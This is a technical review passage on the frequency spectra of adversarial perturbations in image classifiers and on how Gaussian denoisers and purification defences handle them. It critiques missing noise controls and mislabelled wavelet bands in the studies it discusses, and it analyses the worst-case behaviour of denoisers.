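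A disturbance that is strongest at low frequencies can still give a rising curve, as long as it falls off more slowly than the image does. If the disturbance has amplitudes of 3, 1 and 0.5 at low, middle and high frequencies, and the image has amplitudes of 100, 10 and 2, the relative changes are 3%, 10% and 25%. Pei and colleagues say that image amplitudes typically fall with the second or third power of frequency, which is steeper than the 1/f rule, so a wide range of perturbations would give a rising curve.

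Phase errors grow for the same reason. The image's Fourier coefficient at one frequency can be drawn as an arrow whose angle is the phase, with the disturbance as a shorter arrow attached to its tip. A disturbance of length 1 can turn a coefficient of length 100 by at most 0.6 degrees, but a coefficient of length 2 by up to 30 degrees.

Pei and colleagues' own theory implies this. For the Gaussian noise that diffusion purification adds to an image, they derive the variance of the phase change, in squared radians, as

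1/√(1 − 1/SNR²) − 1

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the amplitude of the image at that frequency divided by the amplitude of the noise, after the scaling that the diffusion process applies to each. The noise is equally strong at every frequency on average, while the image weakens, so the ratio falls and the phase variance rises. The phase errors in the table are the square roots of this formula for ratios of 100, 10 and 2, converted to degrees. (The formula is an approximation that needs a ratio above 1. An exact calculation gives 21 degrees instead of 22.5 in the last row.)

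Pei and colleagues' result for amplitude has the same consequence. When the image is much stronger than the noise, the variance of the amplitude change is about the same at every frequency. The image's amplitude falls with frequency, so the change as a percentage of that amplitude again rises. By the measure they applied to attacks, Gaussian noise therefore also does the most damage at high frequencies, although they use their theorems to argue that, unlike attacks, it damages all frequencies indiscriminately.

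They report no control with Gaussian noise of equal norm. Their measurement still supports the claim that an attacked image keeps its low frequencies relatively well, which is useful to anyone trying to restore the image. But without the control, it doesn't establish that the perturbation's energy lies at high frequencies, or that the perturbation differs from noise at all.

One of the two plots in *MANI-Pure* has a similar problem. It compares the spectra of clean and adversarial images, which nearly coincide at low and middle frequencies and diverge at high ones. When a disturbance has random phase, its energy adds to the image's, so the combined amplitude is the square root of the sum of the squares. The flat disturbance in the table would therefore raise the image's amplitude by 0.005% at low frequencies, 0.5% at middle ones and 12% at high ones, and its curve would also visibly diverge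 from the clean one only at high frequencies. Because the plot has no curve for images with Gaussian noise, it doesn't show whether the adversarial perturbation is concentrated at high frequencies or flat.

### Wavelet bands in the wrong order

In a 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues used wavelet packets instead of the Fourier transform. A wavelet packet decomposition splits a signal into a low-frequency half, labelled a, and a high-frequency half, labelled d. It then splits each half again, so three rounds give eight bands with labels such as aaa and daa. They decomposed clean images and their FGSM and PGD versions this way, using three datasets and four network types.

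In each band, the paper measured the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial coefficients, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was lowest in the daa band, at 0.6473 on average, followed by dad at 0.6915. The abstract describes the affected bands as "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands", but the conclusion places them in a different part of the spectrum, as "lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands".

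The numbers are more consistent with the conclusion's version, at least on which half the bands come from. According to *Wavelet Packets*, the guide to the PyWavelets software library for such decompositions, labels are read from left to right, so da is one half of d. The study's figure caption instead assigns da to a, and ad and dd to d.

A band's similarity should lie roughly between those of its two halves, so the similarities can be used to test the two readings. The similarity for d is 0.7826. Under the library's labels, the halves of d are da (0.6755) and dd (0.8228), and 0.7826 lies between them. Under the caption's assignment, the halves are ad (0.9267) and dd, and 0.7826 is well below both, so the caption is very unlikely to be right. Every other split also passes this test if the labels are read from left to right.

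There is a further twist, which changes the meaning of "lower-frequency components". After each split, the method keeps only every second value. Take the fastest possible oscillation, +1, −1, +1, −1. Every second value of it is +1, so what remains is constant, and the next split puts it in the low half. Inside a high-frequency band, the order of frequencies is therefore reversed, and daa is the highest band of all eight. PyWavelets gives the full order, and sorting the study's averages by it produces this:

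| Band, from lowest to highest frequency | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.9713 |
| add | 0.9385 |
| ada | 0.8994 |
| dda | 0.8506 |
| ddd | 0.7702 |
| dad | 0.6915 |
| daa | 0.6473 |

The similarity falls at every step. If the study used the standard labels, as the test above suggests, the puzzling pattern is a simple trend from low to high frequency, with no special concentration inside the low-frequency band. The study does not report this reordering, which is an inference from its published averages.

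Flat noise would again tend to produce this kind of trend. Cosine similarity depends on how large the disturbance is relative to the image, and the same disturbance changes a weak band's coefficients proportionally more than a strong band's, as the last column of the earlier table shows. If the disturbance is unrelated to the image, a similarity of 0.9996 means that it is about 3% as strong as the image in that band, and 0.6473 means about 118%. A flat disturbance would produce both values if the images were roughly 40 times weaker in the top band than in the bottom one, which also contains the average brightness. That is plausible for photographs, but the study has no Gaussian control to test this explanation.

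The study's attack experiments suggest that low similarity should not be equated with vulnerability. When Zhang and colleagues confined a different attack to a single band, it succeeded on 95.5% of images in aaa, the band with the highest similarity, compared with 63.7% in daa and 82.2% in dad.

### Most frequencies are high

Even an absolute measure can mislead when it adds up energy over a range of frequencies. The square of frequencies in the lower half of the range on both axes covers only a quarter of the grid, so noise with a flat spectrum has 75% of its energy outside that square. A perturbation with 75% of its energy outside the square is therefore no more concentrated at high frequencies than the noise is.

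The share of noise energy that counts as high-frequency depends on where the boundary between low and high frequencies is set. Yin and colleagues scored common image corruptions by the share of their energy in a block of 27×27 frequencies around the highest one, on the 32×32 grid. Noise with a flat spectrum would score 27²/32², or 71%, so a corruption that scores 60% has a larger share of low-frequency energy than flat noise, even though most of its energy counts as high-frequency.

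Curves that plot the sum over each ring of frequencies have the same problem. The number of coefficients in a ring grows in proportion to its radius, so for noise with a flat spectrum, the sum rises linearly with radius while the average stays level.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed PGD perturbations on ImageNet images for eleven networks, with a budget of 4/255. They kept only the successful perturbations, which left about 1,900 images per network. In all eleven networks, the perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones.

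In their results section they report summing the power around each ring, but in their methods section they report averaging it. If they averaged, the rise is a departure from Gaussian noise and good evidence that these perturbations are weighted towards high frequencies. If they summed, the power of Gaussian noise would also rise, because rings at higher frequencies are larger. Their range ends at 112 cycles per image. Of the energy that flat noise has up to that frequency, 75% lies above 56 cycles and only 0.1% lies below 3.5.

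Running a Gaussian perturbation through the same code would have resolved the ambiguity. Shao and colleagues had four control networks, including one that learned from random signals, but these controlled for the training method, not the perturbation. The ambiguity affects their main results less, because those results compare networks with one another and the rings are the same size for every network.

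The other plot in *MANI-Pure* shows the spectra of perturbations from several common attacks, without reference to the image. Huang, Wu and colleagues interpret it as showing that the perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies. This is better evidence than their comparison of clean and adversarial images, but to judge how strong it is, we again need to know whether each point is an average or a sum. The plot also has no Gaussian curve for comparison.

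*MANI-Pure* compares adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence from the adversarial perturbations was 0.4988 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.1628 for the paper's own noise, which it adapts to the image's spectrum. Neither number is specific to frequency. A difference in overall strength could account for the 0.4988 figure, because two bell curves with the same mean can have a divergence of about 0.5 when one is 2.5 times as wide as the other.

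### A flat spectrum does not imply randomness

A flat spectrum, which Yin and colleagues found with a careful absolute measurement, doesn't show that a perturbation is essentially Gaussian noise or that a denoiser trained on such noise will remove it. For example, an image of a single bright pixel on a black background also has a flat spectrum, but it isn't Gaussian noise.

Take a black 32×32 image and set the pixel at row a, column b to 1. The sum in the Fourier transform then has only one non-zero term:

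F(u, v) = e^(−2πi(ua + vb)/32)

A single pixel of value 1 in an otherwise black 32×32 image has an amplitude of exactly 1 at all 1,024 frequencies. Gaussian noise with σ = 1/32 has the same expected energy and the same typical amplitude at every frequency, but it covers the whole image with faint static. The two differ in their phases, which advance in regular steps for the pixel and are random for the noise, but an amplitude spectrum omits phase. Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood removes the bright pixel completely but only weakens the static.

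Averaging over images can also produce a flat spectrum even if no individual perturbation has one. For example, if each of many perturbations is a regular stripe pattern, and together they cover all frequencies equally, their average spectrum is flat. Ruling this out requires examining the spectra of individual perturbations as well as their mean.

Yin and colleagues showed that two disturbances with matching average spectra can affect a model differently, although they studied simulated fog and not an attack. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on images containing random noise with the same typical amplitude at each frequency as the fog. The model was less accurate on foggy images than an ordinarily trained one, scoring 90.9% against 96.1% on the lightest fog and 46.3% against 74.3% on the heaviest. Its accuracy should have improved if the spectrum were what mattered. Fog has most of its energy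 at low frequencies, and the model had become more robust to individual low-frequency patterns, but this did not make it more robust to fog.

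## Why the spectrum changes with the data, the model and the attack

Gaussian noise has the same flat spectrum on every image and in front of every classifier. Adversarial perturbations do not, because PGD and FGSM compute them from the gradient g = ∇ₓL, which depends on both the image and the classifier. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by about g·δ. For one colour channel of N × N pixels, the same quantity in terms of frequencies is

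g · δ = (1/N²) Σ G*(u, v) · P(u, v)

where G and P are the Fourier transforms of g and δ, the asterisk reverses the sign of the phase, and the sum runs over all frequencies. A frequency adds to the loss only if the classifier responds to it (G is not zero) and the attack puts energy there (P is not zero). Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest rise comes from making δ proportional to g, which gives δ exactly the gradient's spectrum.

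An ℓ∞ attack keeps only the signs of the gradient, which alters the spectrum. Suppose the gradient consists of smooth vertical stripes, with four cycles across a 32×32 image. Taking the signs turns them into hard-edged stripes, each four pixels wide and alternately positive and negative, with 85% of their energy at four cycles and 15% at twelve. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) points out that this step moves energy from low frequencies to high ones. Some of the high-frequency energy in an ℓ∞ perturbation may therefore come from the attack's arithmetic rather than from the classifier.

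The gradient's own spectrum comes from training. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) derives this for a linear classifier after a single training step. The classifier's weights are then the sum of all training examples, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its class. The weight on a pattern that correlates with the class grows in proportion to the number of examples N, while variation unrelated to the class partly cancels and grows only with √N. With 10,000 examples, a class pattern of size 5 and unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1, the weight on the class pattern is 500 times the typical weight in any other direction. Nearly all the energy of an attack on this classifier would therefore go into the class pattern.

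Perturbations don't necessarily copy the spectrum of the images. As a toy calculation, not a result from these papers, suppose a coarse pattern with amplitude 100 and a fine one with amplitude 2 are equally reliable signs of the class. For both to contribute equally to a linear score, the classifier must give the fine pattern fifty times the weight of the coarse one. An ℓ2 perturbation then has fifty times the amplitude in the fine pattern. A classifier that relies on faint detail is therefore easy to attack at high frequencies.

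### The data

Classifiers use detail that people cannot see. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, within 12 cycles of the centre of the spectrum, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. They show eight test images for which a ResNet-18 correctly classified both the original and the high-frequency part, which looks nearly blank to a person. It misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original.

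Eight selected images can show that this happens, but they can't show how often. In a broader test, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only one part of the spectrum and tested them on ordinary images. Training on frequencies up to 16 cycles gave 77.1% accuracy, compared with 20.0% for frequencies beyond 4 cycles and 9.2% for those beyond 8, which is about the same as guessing among ten classes. The test puts the high-frequency networks at a disadvantage, because ordinary images also contain strong low frequencies that were missing from their training images. When Yin and colleagues filtered both the training and the test images, ImageNet models reached about 50% accuracy on high-frequency detail so faint that it had to be amplified for display.

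Classifiers rely on fine detail more for some datasets than for others. Maiya and colleagues compared ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves, with 64 frequencies. During training they randomly set 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter to zero, then tested the models on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing most of the highest quarter had little or no effect, except on CIFAR-10.

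The gradients followed the same division. For each model, Maiya and colleagues took the DCT of the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation. It leaned towards high frequencies for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model and towards low and middle ones for the other two datasets. Attacks that could use only one frequency at a time agreed: on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, the high frequencies did more damage. The paper concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon and "are simply dataset dependent". (A revised version appeared in 2023 as *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*.)

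This need not conflict with the flat CIFAR-10 spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured, because one team measured a gradient and the other measured finished PGD perturbations. Maiya and colleagues also displayed their maps with histogram equalisation, which spreads the values evenly over the colour scale and makes even a slight slope look steep. Their maps are therefore good evidence for the order of the datasets but poor evidence for how much they differ.

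Image size also affects what the frequency numbers mean. The 64 frequencies belong to the standard DCT of an 8×8 block of pixels. They form a grid of eight horizontal by eight vertical frequencies, numbered 0 to 63 in a zigzag from the lowest corner to the highest. Number 1 is a wave that completes half a cycle every eight pixels in one direction and doesn't vary in the other. That is 2 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image but 14 across an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide, so the same number can correspond to a whole object in one dataset and to its texture in the other. Maiya and colleagues checked for an effect of size by shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and training new models, and they report similar behaviour. They also found the same trends with VGG-16 and with an ℓ2 attack.

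The frequencies that do more damage seem to depend on a dataset's classes as well as its pixels. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but ten times as many classes. It filtered PGD perturbations down to equally wide frequency bands and found that the high-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-10, while the low-frequency part did more on CIFAR-100.

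### Swapping high and low frequencies

Comparing datasets doesn't show why the spectrum changes, because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in image size, number of classes, subject matter and how models are trained on them, and any of these could shift it. To isolate one factor, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took the DCT of every image, flipped it horizontally and vertically so that the lowest frequencies swapped with the highest, and transformed it back. The resulting images look like static to a person, but they lose no information because the flip is reversible.

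They then trained new networks on the flipped images. A DenseNet-121 could still learn from these, reaching 91.2% accuracy on flipped CIFAR-10 compared with 93.0% on the original. The perturbations should have stayed at the same frequencies if the network's design or the attack determined those frequencies, and moved if they followed the information in the data.

With adversarial training on the original CIFAR-10 images, ℓ2 PGD perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies from the first epoch (a pass through the training data) to the last. With adversarial training on the flipped images, their energy stayed at high frequencies throughout, with hardly any at low ones. Both runs used the same labels and type of network, and the same images apart from the flip, so this experiment supports a causal claim that a comparison of CIFAR-10 with ImageNet cannot.

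This spectral result covers only one network during adversarial training. For ordinarily trained networks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins, the length of the smallest perturbation in a given frequency band that changes the prediction. A small margin means the network relies on that band. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, and the flip reversed this. On CIFAR-10, margins were fairly even across the spectrum, so a flip could not change them much. The reversal was not exact, which leaves some role for the network's design.

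In a second intervention, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed information instead of moving it, deleting everything outside a 16×16 block of low DCT frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images became almost insensitive to high-frequency perturbations, yet still classified 89.7% of the ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on the original images classified only 27.5% correctly when the high frequencies were removed, so it depended on detail that was mostly unnecessary for the task.

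The dependence on high frequencies is easy to undo. Training the ordinary network for a few more epochs on the filtered images, with a small learning rate, made it insensitive to high frequencies too. In another run, a network learned to classify both low-frequency and high-frequency versions of CIFAR-10. After further training without the high-frequency images, its accuracy on them fell from 57.3% to 10.0%. Adding them back to the training set raised it to 59.1%.

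The data alone doesn't determine the spectrum, because a network may not use all the information available. LeNet and ResNet-18 models trained normally on MNIST relied mainly on low frequencies. But a ResNet-18 trained with the low frequencies removed reached 98.7% accuracy on test images filtered the same way, so the high frequencies evidently contain enough information to classify nearly every digit.

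### Training

Yin and colleagues measured a model's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a striped pattern of that frequency to every image, with a fixed ℓ2 norm and a random sign, and recording the error rate. On CIFAR-10 the norm was 4, more than twice the maximum of 1.74 for a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The model with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies.

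Two kinds of training changed the map in similar ways. One was Gaussian augmentation, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images, here with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. The other was adversarial training. Both made the model much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. The same trade appears in the models' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with common kinds of damage:

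| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Altered contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Gaussian augmentation probably changes the spectrum because it leaves the model little to gain from learning fine patterns. In noise with σ = 0.1, whose typical amplitude is 3.2, a coarse pattern with amplitude 100 remains a reliable sign of the class, but a fine one with amplitude 2 disappears. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have much less energy at high frequencies.

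Noise cannot explain the shift under adversarial training, because the training perturbations need not have much energy at high frequencies. In the runs by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, they had hardly any, yet the model's margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to training being sensitive to small changes in the examples. Moving the examples slightly in one direction can make a network stop using information in another. They demonstrate this on synthetic data, where a small change in one feature made a network switch abruptly from one feature to the other.

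Maiya and colleagues dispute that adversarial training generally moves a model from high to low frequencies. Their CIFAR-10 model did move this way, but their ImageNet and TinyImageNet models already favoured low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated them further there. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet map, in which the ordinary model was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, does not necessarily contradict this. The map covers only frequencies up to 31 cycles per image in each direction, out of a possible 112 for images 224 pixels wide, and nearly all of it lies in what Maiya and colleagues would call low frequencies.

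The spectrum may also change during training. A linear classifier with random starting weights has a gradient with a flat spectrum, like Gaussian noise. Each update adds a mixture of training images, which have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the perturbations should move towards low frequencies too. This prediction holds best early in training. Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 learned coarse patterns first. After one epoch, it already classified about 40% of the training images correctly from only the frequencies within 4 cycles. It learned finer detail later, which should move some of the gradient's energy back towards high frequencies.

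Making a model rely on low frequencies does not by itself make it robust. *A Spectral Perspective* trained a ResNet-18 model on CIFAR-10 images that kept only a 16×16 block of low frequencies. The attack shifted to the frequencies the model still used, so the perturbations had more energy at low frequencies and their average spectrum showed the square outline of the filter. The model classified 92.0% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% under twenty steps of PGD, compared with 51.7% for an adversarially trained model.

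### Architecture

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, which build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and can relate distant patches directly. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two by removing high frequencies from clean and adversarial images and gradually restoring them. This measures which frequencies of a perturbation do the damage, rather than how its energy is spread across frequencies.

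Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations harm convolutional networks through middle and high frequencies, and transformers through low and middle ones. Four convolutional networks did about equally badly on clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images when only the low frequencies were present. As the researchers restored higher frequencies, accuracy on the adversarial images rose to around 40%, then fell to zero. Three transformers were already 10 to 20 percentage points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies. The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four attacks, including AutoAttack.

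The comparison is less reliable at low frequencies. In *A Spectral Perspective*, an ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 17.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly when a filter left just the lowest 8×8 block of frequencies. An attack could therefore lower accuracy there by at most 18 percentage points, however harmful its low frequencies were. A network that is more accurate on such blurred images has more accuracy to lose, which may explain part of the difference between the two designs.

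Chen and colleagues ran another test that avoids this problem. They combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the clean one, and vice versa, so that the network always received a complete image. The middle and high frequencies caused the errors in an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused them in an adversarially trained one. They report this test only for ResNet-18, so it supports their claim about convolutional networks, but their claim about transformers has weaker evidence.

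Shao and colleagues tested whether the frequencies a model relies on explain its robustness. Seven of their eleven networks had been trained to imitate activity recorded in successive areas of the human visual system, and networks trained on later areas were more robust. They measured the share of each network's perturbation energy in different frequency bands, then ranked the networks by that share and by robustness. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 for frequencies between 28 and 56 cycles per image, a band important for human object recognition. It was 0.87 below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 between 56 and 112 cycles.

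Taken alone, these correlations suggest that a network becomes robust by relying on the frequencies people use. Shao and colleagues tested this by training networks to rely on a chosen frequency band. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases outside that band, so that only the band still carried usable information. The perturbation spectra confirmed that the networks came to rely on it more.

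Networks that favoured the 28–56 band became less robust than the baseline, and the stronger version of the training reduced their robustness further. Favouring low frequencies helped slightly at best, although it shifted the spectrum much further than imitating the brain had. Favouring both bands at once also reduced robustness. Scrambled images could have side effects, so the experiment doesn't prove that frequency preference is irrelevant. But it suggests that the correlation of 0.98 is a by-product of whatever makes the brain-guided networks robust, and that a perturbation's spectrum is not a reliable measure of vulnerability.

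### The attacker's search space

The attacker's choices also shape the spectrum, even when the data and the model stay the same. Most attacks search over pixel values, but *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches over the compressed code that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to represent pictures. The decoder that turns this code into an image tends to convert small changes in the code into smooth changes over many pixels.

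On 100 ImageNet images, the perturbations from this search had more of their energy at low frequencies than those from any of the attacks compared. Shaar and colleagues averaged the power around each ring of frequencies instead of summing it, so the steep fall in their curve is a real difference from Gaussian noise. The perturbations also followed the shapes of objects, while those from pixel-based attacks looked like diffuse texture.

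The search space is probably only one cause of the low-frequency concentration. The attack also smooths the change in the code every ten steps, and it favours changes that survive random resizing and cropping, which fine detail often does not. Shaar and colleagues tested how each component affects attack success and image quality, but they don't report a separate spectrum for each. A version without smoothing would show how much of the concentration comes from the decoder.

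The measured difference also includes errors unrelated to the attack, because encoding and decoding an image changes it even if nobody alters the code. Judging by the paper's image-quality figures, this alone typically changes each pixel value by about 13/255, compared with about 20/255 for the full attack, so the encoding and decoding error has roughly 40% as much energy. The full change also exceeds the nominal ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, because the attack penalises larger changes without forbidding them. The experiment therefore shows that successful perturbations can be mostly low-frequency, but not that this is possible within the stated budget.

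### What a measured spectrum describes

"The spectrum of adversarial perturbations" can only mean the average spectrum of the perturbations that a particular attack found for a particular model and dataset, whereas the spectrum of Gaussian noise follows from the noise's definition. This average is useful for comparing two models under the same attack, or for finding out which information a model uses.

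The measured spectrum of PGD perturbations cannot describe every δ within the budget that would cause an error. Yin and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model failed under simple stripes at nearly every frequency, without any search for the worst pattern, so they expected an attacker restricted to low frequencies to find errors easily. A denoiser tuned to the PGD spectrum therefore depends on the attacker continuing to use PGD in the same way, and on the classifier staying the same, since a few more epochs of training can change which frequencies matter.

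## What a denoiser trained on Gaussian noise does to an adversarial perturbation

The Wiener filter is the linear denoiser with the lowest average squared error, and its effect on a perturbation takes only a line of algebra. It multiplies each frequency of the input by a fixed number g, called the gain. Let S be the average power of images at one frequency and σ² the power of the noise there. Multiplying by g loses some of the image, which adds (1 − g)²S to the squared error, and leaves some of the noise, which adds g²σ². The sum is smallest when

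g = S/(S + σ²)

| Image power ÷ noise power | Amplitude kept | Energy kept | Amplitude kept by a filter set for a tenth of the noise power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.8% | 50% |

The denoiser's gains apply to everything in the input, including a perturbation. A perturbation at low frequencies, where images have most of their energy, passes through almost unchanged. A perturbation with a flat spectrum loses the same share of its energy as Gaussian noise does.

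Setting the denoiser for stronger noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's fine detail, because the filter applies the same gains to both. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has about a tenth of the power of noise with σ = 0.1. Where the image and the σ = 0.1 noise have equal power, a filter set for the perturbation's power keeps 91% of the amplitude, while one set for σ = 0.1 keeps 50%.

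For a linear classifier, a linear filter doesn't reduce the advantage of a computed perturbation over noise. If H is the filter and w the classifier's weights, the score of the filtered image is w·(Hx) = (Hᵀw)·x, so the filter and classifier together form a linear classifier with weights Hᵀw. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation for these weights is still √n times as effective as a typical noise draw of the same length, or about 55 times on CIFAR-10. Filtering can help if it shrinks the effects of both the perturbation and the noise more than it shrinks the evidence for the correct class, but an adaptive attack can move the perturbation's energy to frequencies where the filter has high gain.

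### The Jacobian of a learned denoiser

A learned denoiser has no fixed gains, because its response depends on the image. For a small perturbation, though, the change in its output is roughly linear:

D(x + δ) ≈ D(x) + J(x)δ

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output value changes with each input value. J(x)δ is the perturbation that remains after denoising and reaches the classifier. In a bias-free denoiser, a network without additive constants, the output equals J(x)x. *JaRS* (2026), a paper on memorised images in diffusion models, describes each row of J(x) in such a denoiser as the weights used to average nearby input values into one output value.

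Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, split the Jacobian into patterns eₖ, each with its own gain λₖ. (This requires a symmetric Jacobian, which the optimal denoiser has exactly and trained ones have approximately.) Applied to a perturbation, the split gives

J(x)δ = Σ λₖ⟨δ, eₖ⟩eₖ

where ⟨δ, eₖ⟩ is the amount of pattern k in δ. If the patterns are fixed and the clean image is available for setting the gains, the best choice is ⟨x, eₖ⟩²/(⟨x, eₖ⟩² + σ²). This is the Wiener gain again, but it uses the strength of a pattern in one particular image instead of the average power at a frequency.

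In a denoiser trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the patterns with high gains were slow oscillations along the contours of the face and within its smooth areas. Patterns with lower gains oscillated faster.

A denoiser that preserves edges also preserves perturbations shaped like those edges. A Wiener filter blurs sharp edges because it weakens the high frequencies they contain. A learned denoiser can keep an edge sharp because it applies gains close to 1 to patterns that follow the contour. A perturbation that darkens one side of the contour therefore passes through nearly unchanged, even if much of its energy is at high frequencies. It is unclear how much real attacks benefit from this, because the evidence that their perturbations follow edges is weak.

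There is also a statistical reason for this. The Jacobian of the optimal denoiser at a noisy image y is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced y, divided by σ². Its gains are therefore high in the directions where those images differ. If a jawline could plausibly lie slightly further left or right, the denoiser has to rely on the input to place it, and a perturbation that nudges the jawline changes the part of the input it relies on.

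### Why low average error is not enough

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also studied artificial images for which average error and worst-case error differ greatly. Each 80 × 80 pixel image showed a disk, and the images varied only in the disk's horizontal position, vertical position and size, and in the brightness of the disk and the background. When the noise is weak, the optimal denoiser has five gains close to 1 and 6,395 close to zero. Its average squared error is σ² times the sum of the gains, or about 5σ², compared with 6,400σ² before denoising. It therefore removes 99.9% of the noise energy, but a small perturbation along any of the five directions passes through almost unchanged.

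The denoiser actually trained on these images was less selective. It also kept oscillations that never occur in the clean images, along the disk's outline and in the background. An adversarial perturbation made of those oscillations could survive denoising too.

Training on squared error keeps the sum of the gains low, but an attacker needs only one high-gain direction to which the classifier is sensitive. The usual measure of denoising quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), has the same limitation because it is also based on average squared error. It is expressed in decibels (dB), and an increase of 10 dB means a tenth of the squared error. At 30 dB, a respectable score, the error in a 224 × 224 colour image has an ℓ2 norm of about 12. Rusak and colleagues' damaging attacks on ResNet-50 had a norm of only 0.12. The denoiser's error is about a hundred times larger but mostly harmless,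 because it rarely points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

Even an optimal denoiser can make a perturbation larger. Suppose that only two clean images exist, that they are equally likely, and that they are 4σ apart. The optimal output is a weighted average of the two. Near either image, the denoiser multiplies a small change along the line between them by about 0.005, but at the midpoint it multiplies the change by 4. An input on this line that is 3σ from the first image, and so past the midpoint, comes out 3.9σ from it, almost at the second image. Random noise crosses the midpoint in only about 2% of draws, so the average error remains low. But an adversarial perturbation aimed at the second image needs a length of only slightly more than 2σ to cross it, while a typical noise draw on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 55σ.

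Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, analysed a more favourable case, an idealised filter that leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. It still fails when the classifier's decision boundary is very close to the image, because even a small remaining perturbation then crosses it. This is a realistic worry because, for the ImageNet photograph that Ford and colleagues examined, the nearest error was only 0.024 away, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation of length about 12. A denoiser might have to remove more than 99% of the perturbation in the direction of that error.

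Stalder and colleagues also tested a real edge-preserving filter, the bilateral filter, on CIFAR-10. It averages each pixel with neighbours that are close by and similar in colour. Using it during training and testing raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 1.0% under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of about 8/255, and from 1.3% to 11.9% under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.51. Adding Gaussian noise before the filter gave 36.5% and 58.5% respectively, so the filter alone contributed little against the ℓ∞ attack.

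### A denoiser that had never seen an attack

A Gaussian denoiser can still do very well against an oblivious attack. Gu and Rigazio (2014) tested this on MNIST in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They computed perturbations that made each of four small classifiers misclassify almost every test image. They then passed the perturbed images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs an image, and gave the output to the classifier. They trained one kind of autoencoder on images with Gaussian noise and another on adversarial images.

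| Error rate on adversarial images | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder-based classifier | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur, kernel size 5 | 43.5% | 47.0% | 68.3% | 53.8% |
| Autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 5.0% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
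| Autoencoder trained on perturbations of the same classifier | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Gu and Rigazio describe the autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 as almost as good as one trained on adversarial images. That is fair compared with an error rate of 100%, but the Gaussian autoencoder left two to four times as many errors as one trained on adversarial images made for the same classifier. The gap was smaller when the adversarial training images came from a different classifier. For the convolutional network, autoencoders trained on those images left 7.6% to 8.3% errors, only slightly below the 9.1% left by the Gaussian autoencoder.

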